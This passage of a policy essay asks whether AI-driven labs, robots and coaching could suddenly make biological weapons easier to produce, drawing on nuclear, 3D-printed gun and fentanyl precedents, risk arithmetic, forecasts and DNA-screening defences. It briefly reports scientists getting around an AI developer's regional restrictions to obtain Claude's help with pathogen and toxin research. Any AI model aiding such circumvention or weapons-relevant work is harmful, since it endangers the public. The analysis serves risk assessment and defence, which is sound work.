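OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a similar division of labour. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes a language model connected to Ginkgo's fully automated cloud laboratory, which customers can use remotely. In two months, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of making a protein by about 40% compared with an earlier benchmark. More than two dozen of the paper's authors worked at Ginkgo. We can't tell from the author list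 who did what, but the project clearly drew on a large and experienced organisation.

At the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, robots make and test new materials at about 100 times the speed of a human researcher. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) reports that a jammed rack or a spilled sample can stop all work until a graduate student logs in and fixes the problem. The results also need checking. The A-Lab's scientists had to correct a 2023 paper after outside researchers questioned whether its materials were new. More generally, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wrote in her 2014 book that new machines rarely automate every part of a task and that users need enough skill to notice and correct errors.

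That argument applies most strongly to someone who buys a machine and tries to run it alone. Libya and Iraq both acquired centrifuges for enriching uranium, and inspectors later found them still in their crates because nobody knew how to use them. A customer of a remote laboratory doesn't have this problem, because the laboratory's staff already know how to run the machines.

### General-purpose robots

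A robot that could use ordinary laboratory equipment would be a bigger change than a purpose-built laboratory, because its owner would not need an operator. OpenAI's 2025 project included an early version, built by Red Queen Bio and Robot on Rails, that reads a protocol in plain English, finds the tubes and plates with a camera and carries out the steps. When the robot did the work, an improved protocol gave a 2.13-fold gain over the standard one, close to the 2.39-fold gain that human scientists had measured.

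But the robot grew only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as the scientists did, so even with the improved protocol it produced fewer than a quarter as many as a scientist using the standard one. OpenAI suggests this may be partly due to fine details in how people handle cells. The robot could show which protocol was better, but it lacked some of the skill that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes.

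Robots outside the laboratory have since improved. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), Google DeepMind reported that a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid. The best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at ten kinds of task. Neither test involved laboratory work.

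Such rates are still low for long procedures. If a robot succeeded at each operation 96% of the time and could not correct its mistakes, it would finish a series of 50 operations only 13% of the time. A machine could fail only about once in 16,000 operations to have an even chance of completing a run as long as AutoDNA's without help. Real laboratories can repeat a failed step, so their machines don't need to be quite that reliable. But the robot must first notice the failure, which in biology may not show for days.

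### A sudden advance is different from sudden access

A technical advance moves people across a threshold only if they have access to it. AutoDNA was a large advance in November 2026, but it changed almost nothing for people outside the university that built it. Similarly, Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* describes AI agents connected to the company's own laboratory robots, which have already found molecules that bind tightly to cancer targets. Outsiders can read the publications but can't use the robots.

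The production barrier can also fall without a scientific breakthrough, and someone who watched only for scientific advances would miss it. For example, a company might improve a private laboratory a little each year and then open it to the public. The barrier would then fall for every customer the company accepted.

| Possible change | Where the skill would be | Who could refuse | How quickly it would reach people |
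|---|---|---|---|
| AI coaching | Partly in the model, but the user still does the handwork | The developer, if the model is closed | At once, followed by weeks to years of practice |
| Remote automated laboratory | With the operator's staff | The operator | Soon after opening, up to its capacity |
| Automated laboratory that the user buys | With the buyer's technicians | The seller, at the time of sale | Slowly, as sales grow |
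| General-purpose robot | In the machine, if it becomes reliable enough | The software company, if the robot needs its servers | Slowly through sales, but software updates could be sudden |

Price and adoption figures would show which of these is happening, but few have been published. OpenAI, Turner and 江 do not give a price for the systems they describe or the number of outside users. The 40% saving in the Ginkgo project applies to the protein, so it can't be used to estimate what a customer would pay for two months of laboratory time. The most useful data would be the price of a typical experiment, the number of paying customers without laboratory training, and the range of work that operators accept.

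If price is the main obstacle, access will probably widen gradually. People's budgets differ widely, so a service that gets cheaper each year will become affordable to one group after another. Access is more likely to widen suddenly when a service is already cheap and something else, such as a restriction to approved institutions, has kept people out.

A company can serve an AI model to millions of people, but a remote laboratory can run only as many experiments at once as its instruments allow. Suppose a remote laboratory signed up 10,000 customers in its first week and could run 50 projects at a time, each lasting two months like the one at Ginkgo. It would complete 300 projects a year, so the last customer would wait more than 33 years. Small projects would take less time and the company could build more capacity, but expanding takes money and construction. The barrier would fall for each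 customer when their project began, which could be long after they signed up.

The operator of a remote laboratory can also refuse requests. This is the main reason that lowering the production barrier for everyone through such a laboratory would be less dangerous than the laboratory's reach suggests. The operator knows who its customers are and what they have asked for, and can stop an experiment that is already running. It sees the whole procedure, whereas a DNA supplier sees only an order.

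AutoDNA shows that these controls don't come automatically. It tests its code in a simulation before running it, which can catch mistakes such as measuring before the sample is in place, but a harmful experiment with no mistakes would pass. Haibo Chen, one of the scientists behind AutoDNA, says the laboratory would need a separate safety and security plan that includes human approval and the ability to pause experiments. James Zou, who wrote a commentary on the work, recommends screening experiments before they start. Turner also recommends controls on who has access, records of who approved what, and tests of whether the complete system catches prohibited work.

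Refusal works only if the operator can recognise a dangerous request and the customer cannot take it to a less careful rival. If there were only a few large operators, however, governments could inspect all of them, which they could not do with thousands of privately owned machines.

Two premises of the overhang argument are therefore in tension. A remote laboratory could satisfy simultaneity because it might reach many people in the same year, but its operator could keep out those who seemed dangerous. Machines that people own would be harder to control, but they would spread only as fast as they were sold and installed, which gives defenders more time to respond.

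General-purpose robots could escape that trade-off. Suppose a million households and small businesses bought them over ten years for cleaning, packing and cooking, and a software update then made them good at laboratory work. Their abilities would jump overnight despite the gradual sales, as with a software breakthrough in a hardware overhang. Owners would still need a laboratory and materials, and a company could block such work on robots that depended on its servers. It could not do the same to robots that ran an open-weight model on their own computers. No robot has yet shown the necessary skill, but the number already sold would be a better guide to how suddenly this barrier could fall than the date of the next laboratory breakthrough.

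## What happened in other technologies when designs spread before production?

Other technologies in which knowledge spread before the means of production give some idea of how quickly misuse can grow once production becomes easier. Competent physicists have been able to design a nuclear bomb since the 1960s, but the material for one is still hard to make. 3D-printed guns became practical as printers got cheaper and designs improved. Illicit fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, spread when dealers could order it from abroad and no longer needed a chemist.

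### Nuclear weapons

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, set out to learn whether a country without secret information could design a nuclear bomb. It gave the task to physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and had never worked on weapons, and allowed them only unclassified sources. The experiment was named after the "Nth country", meaning whichever one would get the bomb next. According to the laboratory's *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (1967), the physicists needed about three person-years of work over two and a half years, and weapons experts judged their design credible.

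The physicists didn't have to build anything. They also had help that a small country might lack, because when they proposed an experiment, laboratory staff worked out what the result would have been. But they showed that design was no longer the main barrier. The main barrier was fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. According to *Atomic Audit* (1998), edited by Stephen Schwartz, the plants that made this material accounted for more than 80% of spending on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first bombs. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, accounted for about 4%.

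Governments have kept fissile material scarce ever since. International inspectors check civilian nuclear plants, and exporting countries restrict sales of nuclear equipment. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have built their first weapons since China's first test in 1964, and South Africa later dismantled its own. No terrorist group is known to have built a nuclear weapon, although the necessary physics has been public for about sixty years. Latent uplift can evidently last for decades without causing a surge.

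R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist, argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, had already made the barrier much weaker than governments assumed. Centrifuge plants can be far smaller than older enrichment plants and use much less electricity, so they are easier to hide. Kemp reviewed the history of centrifuges in twenty countries and concluded that even developing countries may be able to build basic ones largely by themselves. If so, export controls can't stop a determined government, and policy should pay more attention to why states want nuclear weapons.

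The small number of nuclear states is uncertain evidence against Kemp, because a state that could make a bomb may decide not to. Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Brazil all have centrifuge plants and no nuclear weapons. Among states that did seek weapons, Libya and Iraq never got beyond testing their centrifuges, and Pakistan is the only one of the five newer nuclear states that made its first weapons with uranium from centrifuges.

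Nuclear weapons have therefore clearly stayed hard to produce only for individuals and small groups. For states, production may have become easier without a surge in proliferation, because most did not want the weapons or feared the consequences of building them. Treaties and alliances help explain that restraint, but they have little influence on a small group working in secret.

### What if nuclear weapons had been easy to make?

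In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an "easy nukes" thought experiment in which a nuclear explosion needs no rare material, and anyone can cause one at home with something like sand and a microwave oven. Nobody could have ruled this out before physicists did the research. Bostrom argues that the difficulty of making fissile material was a lucky fact of nature, not a result of policy.

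Bostrom argues that such a discovery would probably have devastated civilisation, even if almost everyone opposed using it. Among billions of people, a few would always be willing to destroy a city out of hatred, mental illness or a wish to blackmail a government. A ban on the materials would fail if they were as common as sand, and police usually arrive after a crime. Bostrom thinks only extremely thorough surveillance, which could stop people before they acted, might keep such a world stable.

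Righetti's rate for people without a science degree is 0.01 attempts per million a year. Applied to the world's eight billion people, it would give a rough estimate of 80 nuclear explosions a year. The true number could be much higher or lower. It could be higher because people who would never start a long laboratory project might attempt an attack if it took only an afternoon.

In the thought experiment, everyone becomes capable as soon as the method is public, so no overhang has time to build up. One would have built up if bomb designs had been public since 1967 and someone had found an easy way to make fissile material in 2000. The 33 years without a terrorist bomb would have been no guide to the years that followed, however reassuring they looked.

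Easy nukes are also an extreme case. A real fall in the production barrier would probably stop somewhere between the difficulty of getting plutonium and that of getting sand, as it did with printed guns and fentanyl.

### Printed firearms

The first printable gun, a single-shot pistol made almost entirely of plastic, appeared online in May 2013. People downloaded the files more than 100,000 times in two days, and newspapers and politicians worried about hijackings and assassinations. *The emergence of 3D-printed firearms* (Schaufelbühl, Florquin and colleagues, 2024) found 186 cases involving 3D-printed firearms worldwide between 2014 and August 2023, mostly from news and police reports. There were fewer than ten a year until 2020, then dozens a year from 2021. *3D-Printed Firearms and Terrorism* (Dass, 2024) counted 165 cases up to March 2024 and found a similar jump between 2020 and 2023.

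American police data also show rapid growth. Police in 20 cities recovered 32 printed guns at crime scenes in 2020 and 325 in 2024, according to WUFT's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes*. The figures come from Everytown (2025), a group that campaigns for gun control. Printed guns are still a small share of the guns recovered. Everytown's full dataset covers about 70,000 recovered guns a year from around fifty cities. Even if the 20 cities accounted for only a third of these, less than 2% of the guns recovered there would be printed.

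More recent figures suggest that growth has been uneven. *Daring AM Guns Teens and the Continued 3D Printing of Firearms*, an article on the trade website 3DPrint.com, counts a record 142 arrests worldwide in 2023 and 64 by the middle of 2024. *NYC ghost gun seizures remain below their recent peak* (Kriegstein, 2026) reports that New York City police recovered 10 "ghost guns", untraceable home-made guns of any kind, in 2020 and 293 in 2025. By 10 August 2026 they had recovered 199, compared with 168 by that date in 2025 and 304 in 2024. The police say that printed guns are still increasing, but the figures don't separate them from guns assembled from parts.

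### Cheaper printers, better designs or more police attention?

Printers have become cheaper. In 2013 two British journalists paid £1,700 for one to print the new pistol, whereas CBS News' *Radical gun rights movement "3D2A" and 3D printers spark rapid rise* gives a current starting price of about $200. Prices fell gradually, partly because important patents expired. Even a gradual fall could help explain a sudden rise after 2020 if many people had been just short of being able to afford a printer.

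The kinds of guns that police find are more informative than the timing. Cheaper printers alone would have led more people to make the 2013 pistol, but most of the guns that Schaufelbühl and colleagues describe combine printed parts with metal ones, which makes them more reliable. Dass found no fully printed guns among far-right cases. Better designs for part-metal guns spread from about 2020. Nicolin, Domit and colleagues (2026), in *Technological Developments in Small Arms*, add that recent designs come with much more detailed instructions, which have substantially lowered the technical barriers.

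Police attention inflates the counts by an unknown amount. Schaufelbühl and colleagues note that police have published more reports on printed guns since 2021, which led to more media coverage. Everytown says 28 cities now collect data on printed guns, but its comparison uses the same 20 cities throughout, which avoids part of this problem. Officers in those 20 cities may still have become better at recognising printed guns. New York has a detective unit for ghost guns and recovered 123 printed ones in 2024, up from 33 the year before. If New York is among the 20 cities, it accounts for 38% of those cities' 2024 total.

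A single police operation can also produce a large seizure count. News Wire's *39 arrested, 67 guns seized in NZ trans-Tasman firearms crackdown* (2026) reports that police in New Zealand seized 1,489 printed gun parts in one week of October 2026. That count depends on the 31 search warrants as well as on how many parts were in circulation.

Greater police attention could explain much of the American increase, but probably not all of it. Suppose officers recognised 20% of the printed guns they recovered in 2020 and 80% in 2024. The true number would then have grown from 160 to about 406, which is two and a half times rather than the recorded ten. If there had been no growth, officers must have missed at least 90% in 2020. That seems unlikely, but a true increase of three or four times is quite possible.

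Better designs were probably the most important cause, since they explain both the timing and the change in the kinds of guns. Cheap printers were also necessary for many of the people who used them. Dass suggests that the pandemic contributed too, because lockdowns led more people to spend time in online communities that share designs. The available data are too limited to calculate each cause's share, because nobody knows how many guns people have printed.

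### When the machines come first

Printed guns are a less exact precedent than their dates suggest, because the designs improved too. The files from 2013 spread widely but described a poor weapon, so cheaper printers alone could add little capability. By the time good designs appeared, many people already owned a printer for other purposes, so a better file could make all of those printers useful for making guns.

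This is closer to the original hardware overhang, or to the household robots that become good at laboratory work after a software update. In these cases, someone watching only for cheaper machines would miss the event that causes the surge.

The difficulty of making printed guns well has kept them from spreading further. Dass says they take considerable skill, time and effort, and that their quality depends heavily on the maker. But some teenagers can make them. Between 2018 and August 2025, GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, found at least 80 cases worldwide that involved young people. New York police say that more than 20% of the printed ghost guns they find are with people under 18, according to CBS News.

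The availability of ordinary guns also affects how many people print them. A gun control lawyer told NPR that printed guns are spreading fastest where gun laws are strictest. Dass similarly observes that far-right extremists in Europe, where an illegal gun can cost about £5,000, have taken up printing, while jihadist groups in regions with plenty of smuggled weapons have mostly ignored it. An easier production method therefore attracts few people who already have something that works better.

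### Illicit fentanyl

Fentanyl has been a medicine since the 1960s, and underground chemists in the United States had learned to make fentanyl-type drugs by the late 1970s. For decades, illegal production led only to small outbreaks. The Legislative Analysis and Public Policy Association's *Synopsis of The Future of Fentanyl and other Synthetic Opioids* (2019) summarises RAND's history of four such outbreaks between 1978 and 2007. Each stayed within a limited area, lasted no more than two years, caused relatively few deaths and was linked to a single secret laboratory. Closing one laboratory could therefore remove most of the supply.

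Brookings' *The Opioid Crisis in America* (2020) attributes the outbreak that began in 2013 to new technologies, a new source of supply in China's chemical industry, and new distribution through the internet and the post. A local dealer could now order a finished product from abroad without knowing how to make it. This resembles the remote automated laboratory, because the customer needed access to the producer but not the producer's skill.

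*The future of fentanyl and other synthetic opioids* (Pardo, Taylor and colleagues, 2019) reports that US deaths involving synthetic opioids rose from roughly 3,000 in 2013 to more than 30,000 in 2018. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) later reported about 74,000 such deaths in 2022, 73,000 in 2023 and 48,000 in 2024. Researchers disagree about how much of the recent fall is due to a shortage of fentanyl, wider use of the overdose treatment naloxone, or fewer people at risk.

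For fentanyl, unlike printed guns, deaths also provide a check on police data. The number of police-seized drug samples containing fentanyl rose from just under 1,000 in 2013 to more than 59,000 in 2017, at least a 59-fold increase. Pardo and colleagues warn that some of this increase may come from greater efforts to find the drug. Over the same four years, deaths involving synthetic opioids rose about ninefold. The two measures need not rise at the same rate, but someone who relied on seizures alone might have greatly overestimated how quickly the harm was growing.

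Existing demand contributed to the crisis along with easier supply. Many Americans were already dependent on prescription opioids or heroin, so there was a large market for a cheap substitute. Fentanyl also spread unevenly, although the post reaches the whole country. By 2019 it dominated drug markets in some parts of the United States and Canada but was less common in others. A product can spread gradually even when a barrier to supplying it falls for everyone, because local sellers and buyers adopt it at different times.

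After 2013, fentanyl no longer came from a single laboratory that could be closed, and the supply also continued after its original route was lost. China placed fentanyl and related drugs under tighter control in 2019, and Mexican criminal groups then supplied much more of the American market, using chemicals from China. Deaths continued to rise for three more years.

### How fast did use grow?

| | Nuclear weapons | Printed firearms | Illicit fentanyl |
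|---|---|---|---|
| When the knowledge was available | By 1967 | 2013, with much better designs from about 2020 | By the late 1970s, to some illegal producers |
| What held use back | Scarce fissile material | Poor designs and more expensive printers | Few producers, which police could close |
| What changed | Centrifuges made production easier for states | Better designs and cheaper printers | Foreign suppliers sold online and by post |
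| Time before a surge | No surge in almost 60 years | About 7 years | About 35 years |
| Growth | 5 new nuclear states since China's first test | Tenfold in 4 years, by police recoveries | Tenfold in 5 years, by deaths |
| What limits it | Control of material, and states' choices | Skill, policing and the availability of other guns | Size of the market, treatment and disruption of supply |

The two surges grew at similar rates. Recoveries of printed guns doubled about every 14 months on average, and deaths involving synthetic opioids about every 18 months. This is slower than in the most alarming version of the overhang argument, in which large numbers of people become capable within weeks, but it was still too fast for many institutions. UNIDIR's *Mitigating the proliferation of 3D-printed small arms and light weapons* (2026) describes a United Nations expert group on the subject that first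 met in June 2026, thirteen years after the first design appeared. The European Commission did not propose common penalties for sharing printable gun designs until February 2026.

Governments acted more effectively when they could identify suppliers. Most ghost guns used to come from kits, and American police recovered about 19,000 of them in 2021, according to CBS News. Everytown reports that recoveries of guns from one major kit maker, Polymer80, fell 43% between 2022 and 2024, after lawsuits and new regulation. Printed guns have no equivalent supplier. Nicolin and colleagues note that printers have so many lawful uses that restricting them would disrupt ordinary business, so they suggest trying to limit the spread of instructions instead. But CBS News cites a 2023 study that found more than 2,100 printable gun plans already online.

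Printer companies could install software that blocks the printing of gun parts, and New York's governor has proposed requiring it. UNIDIR points out that such software would need constant updates, might block harmless objects and could be circumvented. A household robot running an open-weight model would pose much the same problems. A remote laboratory is more like the kit maker, because regulators would know whom to hold responsible.

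Experts did not predict these developments well. In his warning, Kennedy overestimated how many states would get the bomb. People in 2013 expected printed guns to matter sooner than they did, and to be used for hijacking rather than ordinary crime. Pardo and colleagues wrote in 2019 that, ten years earlier, few people would have predicted fentanyl's spread. Because these mistakes were in both directions, they don't support a general rule that experts exaggerate or underestimate new dangers.

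A surge in the ability to make biological weapons would also be much harder to notice. Police could count 32 printed guns and watch the number rise. Suppose the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic grew as fast as the danger from printed guns did, rising tenfold over four years from Righetti's baseline of 0.15% to 1.5%. There would still be about a 97% chance that no such epidemic happened during those years.

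### The cases where nothing happened

Printed guns and fentanyl are well known because their use surged. Researchers write fewer histories of technologies that hardly anyone misused after their designs spread and production became easier. If two out of five technologies with widespread designs and easier production had surges, a surge would be fairly likely, but if only two out of two hundred did, it would be rare. Nobody has a complete list of these technologies, so the famous cases show that a surge is possible but not how likely it is.

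Adding nuclear weapons does not correct for this, because they are just as famous. Production also never became easy for most actors, so nuclear weapons can't show what usually happens when it does. It would be better to follow every technology whose designs became public in a given period, including those that failed commercially or that criminals had no use for.

Comparisons within one technology avoid some of this bias. The United States had at least five fentanyl outbreaks, and only the last became a national crisis. The drug was broadly the same, but supply and distribution had changed. This is probably the best evidence here that access to production can determine whether old knowledge causes a surge. But it is only one comparison, and demand for opioids had also changed.

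Uptake also differed between countries. RAND (2019) notes that fentanyl had appeared in Estonia about twenty years earlier, which was more than a decade before the American crisis. Schaufelbühl and colleagues found 110 of their 186 printed-gun cases in North America, only four in South America and none in Africa. Some of this gap must come from their search, which relied on public reports in a few languages. But the designs were available almost everywhere, so access to a design doesn't determine how many people use it.

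The record of attacks has a similar problem. In 19 of the 20 far-right cases that Dass studied, the authorities stopped the suspects before anyone fired the printed gun. But the database only includes people whom the authorities or the media noticed, so someone who made a gun, hid it and never used it would not appear. The cases therefore don't show that police stop 95% of such plots.

### Profit and ordinary crime

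Profit explains much of the growth in fentanyl. A seller who finds a reliable supplier can reinvest the money, and customers with an addiction come back. Competitors see the profits and copy the method. Nothing comparable rewards a group for making a biological weapon, and a group that succeeded would have strong reasons not to advertise its success. Fentanyl's tenfold growth in five years is therefore a poor basis for forecasting biological attacks, even if biological weapons became just as easy to produce.

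The motives behind printed guns are also mostly ordinary. Dass classifies 60% of cases as criminal and 15% as linked to terrorism. UNIDIR counts at least 52 incidents involving extremists between January 2017 and August 2025, or about six a year worldwide. Money can attract people quickly here too. Schaufelbühl and colleagues describe someone who claimed to have received $21,000 in gift cards for handing in printed guns and parts at an American buyback, where police pay people to surrender weapons. The materials had cost about $50, and the organisers changed the rules.

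Printed guns also benefit from large online communities that test designs, publish improvements and help beginners. Much of this is legal in the United States, and members can openly compare results and learn from each other's mistakes. Someone making a biological weapon in secret has no such community. They could ask an AI model some of the same questions, but the model could not replace thousands of people who had tried the same design.

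Death counts also don't measure how many actors are capable. A few fentanyl producers can supply a whole country, so deaths could rise tenfold even if no more people knew how to make the drug. A count of gun makers, or of dealers with foreign suppliers, would be more relevant to the overhang argument, but nobody has a reliable one.

These differences make a rapid increase in attacks less likely than the fentanyl and gun figures might suggest, but they are less reassuring about total harm. A printed gun can kill a few people at a time and an overdose usually kills one, while Righetti's model concerns epidemics that kill at least 10,000. Even if only one in a thousand of the people who print guns were as interested in biological weapons, that could be too many.

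AI played little part in the early growth of 3D-printed guns or fentanyl, so neither shows how people behave when a model can answer their questions at any hour. Hacking in 2026 is a closer precedent in that respect, although it requires no physical production.

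## Would more capable actors mean more attacks?

If ten times as many people could make a biological weapon, there would not necessarily be ten times as many attacks. The number of attacks also depends on how many capable actors try, and on how many of them get past defences:

attacks per year = capable actors × share who try × share not stopped

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there are 100,000 capable actors, each has a one-in-ten-million chance of attempting an attack in a given year, and defences stop half of the attempts. That gives 0.005 attacks a year, or one every 200 years. The other rows of the table all have ten times as many capable actors.

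| Situation | Chance that each actor tries in a year | Attempts not stopped | Attacks per year | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 in 10 million | 50% | 0.005 | – |
| Only the number of capable actors changes | 1 in 10 million | 50% | 0.05 | 10 times |
| Newcomers are a tenth as likely to try | 1 in 53 million on average | 50% | 0.0095 | 1.9 times |
| Defences improve | 1 in 10 million | 5% | 0.005 | No change |
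| Everyone is twice as likely to try, and defences are overstretched | 2 in 10 million | 75% | 0.15 | 30 times |

The same rise in capability can therefore leave the number of attacks unchanged or multiply it by thirty. The three factors also affect each other. A surge in attempts could overwhelm investigators, and strong defences might deter some people from trying. Some defences also help determine who is capable. Righetti's count of capable people already allows for the chance of getting caught, so adding a separate share for police work to that model could count that chance twice.

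### Why have there been so few biological attacks?

In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, says there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. The deadliest in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people.

One explanation for why biological attacks are rare is that hardly anyone wants to carry one out. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet almost none of the many people with relevant training misuse it. The other explanation is that the difficulty puts people off. Someone who wants to kill many people can usually find an easier method, and may never seriously consider a biological attack.

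Both explanations fit the past, but they have different implications for the future. Suppose 1,000 people would like to cause an epidemic, and ten of them are determined enough to try even with a 1% chance of success. On average, they would succeed 0.1 times. If easier production raised the chance to 10%, the same ten people would succeed once on average. But if difficulty had been deterring others, the better odds might lead 100 people to try, and they would succeed ten times on average. Successes would then rise a hundredfold instead of tenfold, because the number of attempts and the chance of success would each have risen tenfold.

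The example of people with biology doctorates only partly supports the first explanation. By Righetti's estimates, only about 13% of them could complete the work, so difficulty may put off some of them too. They also differ from the people AI would newly enable. Transformer notes that people with a motive for such an attack rarely have the expertise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that AI will make malicious people of average skill capable of one, and thinks there may be many such people.

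Failed attacks are also ambiguous evidence. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, notes that lone attackers and terrorist groups have attempted biological attacks, with limited success because the work is so complex (CNAS (2024)). These attempts show that people who try often fail because the work is difficult, but they don't show how many others are deterred from trying.

Ease of production may matter less for governments. CNAS thinks states are unlikely to launch large biological attacks soon because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. Glenn Cross and Seth Carus argue that advances in biotechnology do not automatically lead to new national weapons programmes, according to a summary of their paper by CGSR (2026), a research centre at the Livermore laboratory.

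Which of the two explanations is right matters most for people without advanced training. Righetti assumes they are much less likely to try than people with biology doctorates, but if that is mainly because they expect to fail, the gap should narrow as the work gets easier. If everyone capable in Righetti's AI scenario tried as often as the doctoral group, the yearly chance of an epidemic would be nearly 7% instead of about 1%.

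People also respond to how easy they think an attack would be, which may differ from how easy it is. Alarming news about AI and weapons could prompt attempts before production gets any easier, and most of those would fail. There is too little evidence to say how strongly difficulty affects intent, but a forecast in which a constant share of people try assumes it has no effect.

### What do forecasters expect?

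Parry and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 respondents how greater capability would change the risk of actual harm. The respondents first estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. They then estimated it again, supposing that researchers had repeated the Active Site laboratory trial with newer AI models and that 25% of the AI group had completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of the internet-only group. The median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift in the laboratory went with only about a twofold rise in estimated risk. When respondents supposed that half of the participants had succeeded, the median was 1.3%.

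The risk may have risen less than the uplift because the definition of an outbreak included laboratory accidents, which have little to do with novices. Suppose that 0.2 percentage points of the original 0.3% came from accidents and from experts who needed no help, and that the other 0.1 points rose in proportion to novices' success. The risk would then be 0.7% after a fivefold rise in success and 1.2% after a tenfold rise, close to what the forecasters said. If so, they expected deliberate attacks by novices to increase about as fast as novices' abilities. But they may instead have expected low intent or good defences to limit the increase. The published results don't separate accidents from attacks, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

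The estimates are also very uncertain. In the first round, the middle half of the forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The range narrowed after respondents learned the real trial results and saw each other's forecasts, but closer agreement doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate. Most respondents had overestimated how well participants in the original trial would do. They also didn't expect fivefold uplift soon. Their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial.

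### What do real users show about intent?

Companies that run AI models can see some of what people try to do with them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used its Claude models for research that could have supported biological weapons. Three cases involved viruses and two involved venoms or toxins. The scientists got around Anthropic's regional restrictions, and several had links to state institutions or funding.

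The amount of help varied. In a bird flu project, safeguards confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which mostly gave clerical help with data analysis and study design. In another case, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The toxin research went ahead largely unhindered because the safeguards were meant to keep novices from making known weapons rather than to stop experts from studying new compounds. Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to verified users.

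None of this shows that anyone wanted to make a weapon. Anthropic says it does not assert harmful intent and that the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat. It also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, mostly ordinary civilian science. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* therefore goes beyond the evidence by describing the five cases as weapons development.

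Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (*Anthropic report*, 2026) that nobody can tell from the cases whether the work was connected to a weapons programme. All the pathogens were existing public health threats, and military institutes also do defensive research. The scientists may have hidden their identities to keep a programme secret, or just to advance their careers with the best tools. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders can't investigate further.

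All five cases involved working scientists, some with access to specialised laboratories, so they also provide little evidence about novices, who matter most to the overhang argument. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and did not report how many novices asked for help with a weapon. It can't see what people do with private copies of open-weight models.

Hacking provides much more evidence of intent. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, including only those with enough detail to analyse. The September report describes political hackers, criminals and state spies who each used AI to attack many victims, in campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. More capability did lead to more harm here, but hacking probably attracts more people because it can be profitable, needs no laboratory and usually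 kills nobody.

### Which defences could absorb a jump?

*Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a summary of research by RAND, says biology currently favours attackers. Defenders' main advantage is that they have more money and infrastructure and can work openly, but this may shrink as biotechnology becomes cheaper. Defenders can use the new technology too, and Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that its potential to expand defences deserves at least as much attention as its dangers. How much the technology helps defenders depends on how long each defence takes to deploy.

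Screening of DNA orders has taken decades to develop in the United States. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis and private organisations began working to prevent misuse. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* dates the first comprehensive federal guidance to 2010. In November 2026 the White House issued a policy with independent checks and penalties, which will take full effect in October 2027, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. Even then, the policy will cover only buyers who receive federal research money, although Congress is considering bills that would go further.

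The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory and could lower the production barrier. These machines will have to block any job that an approved screening system has not authorised. But Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, points out that the rule does not apply to machines already in use. She also notes that synthesis is only one way to alter DNA, and would like more money to go to vaccines and hospitals.

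Outside the United States, progress on screening may depend on commercial pressure. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers might adopt screening to keep access to the American market. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set a goal of having more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers by 2030. Even if the industry reached that goal, up to a fifth of suppliers might still not screen both.

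Better AI could strengthen or weaken screening. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that fixed lists of dangerous sequences will not be enough if new organisms become easy to design, though it says this is well beyond today's AI. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a Google DeepMind proof of concept for marking AI-generated proteins so that DNA suppliers can recognise them. This would help only with designs from tools that add the mark.

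Operators of automated laboratories could check requests from the day they open, without waiting for a law. Software could review far more requests than human staff. Such screening is the defence most likely to keep up with a sudden fall in the production barrier, provided that automated laboratories cause the fall and their operators actually check requests.

Detection and medicine help only after a release, so they reduce the number of deaths more than the number of attacks. The Belfer Center says that health systems often notice an outbreak only after it has begun to spread, and that AI analysis, genetic sequencing and wastewater monitoring could shorten the delay. The same technology that makes laboratory work easier also improves these tools, but governments still have to fund and staff a monitoring network.

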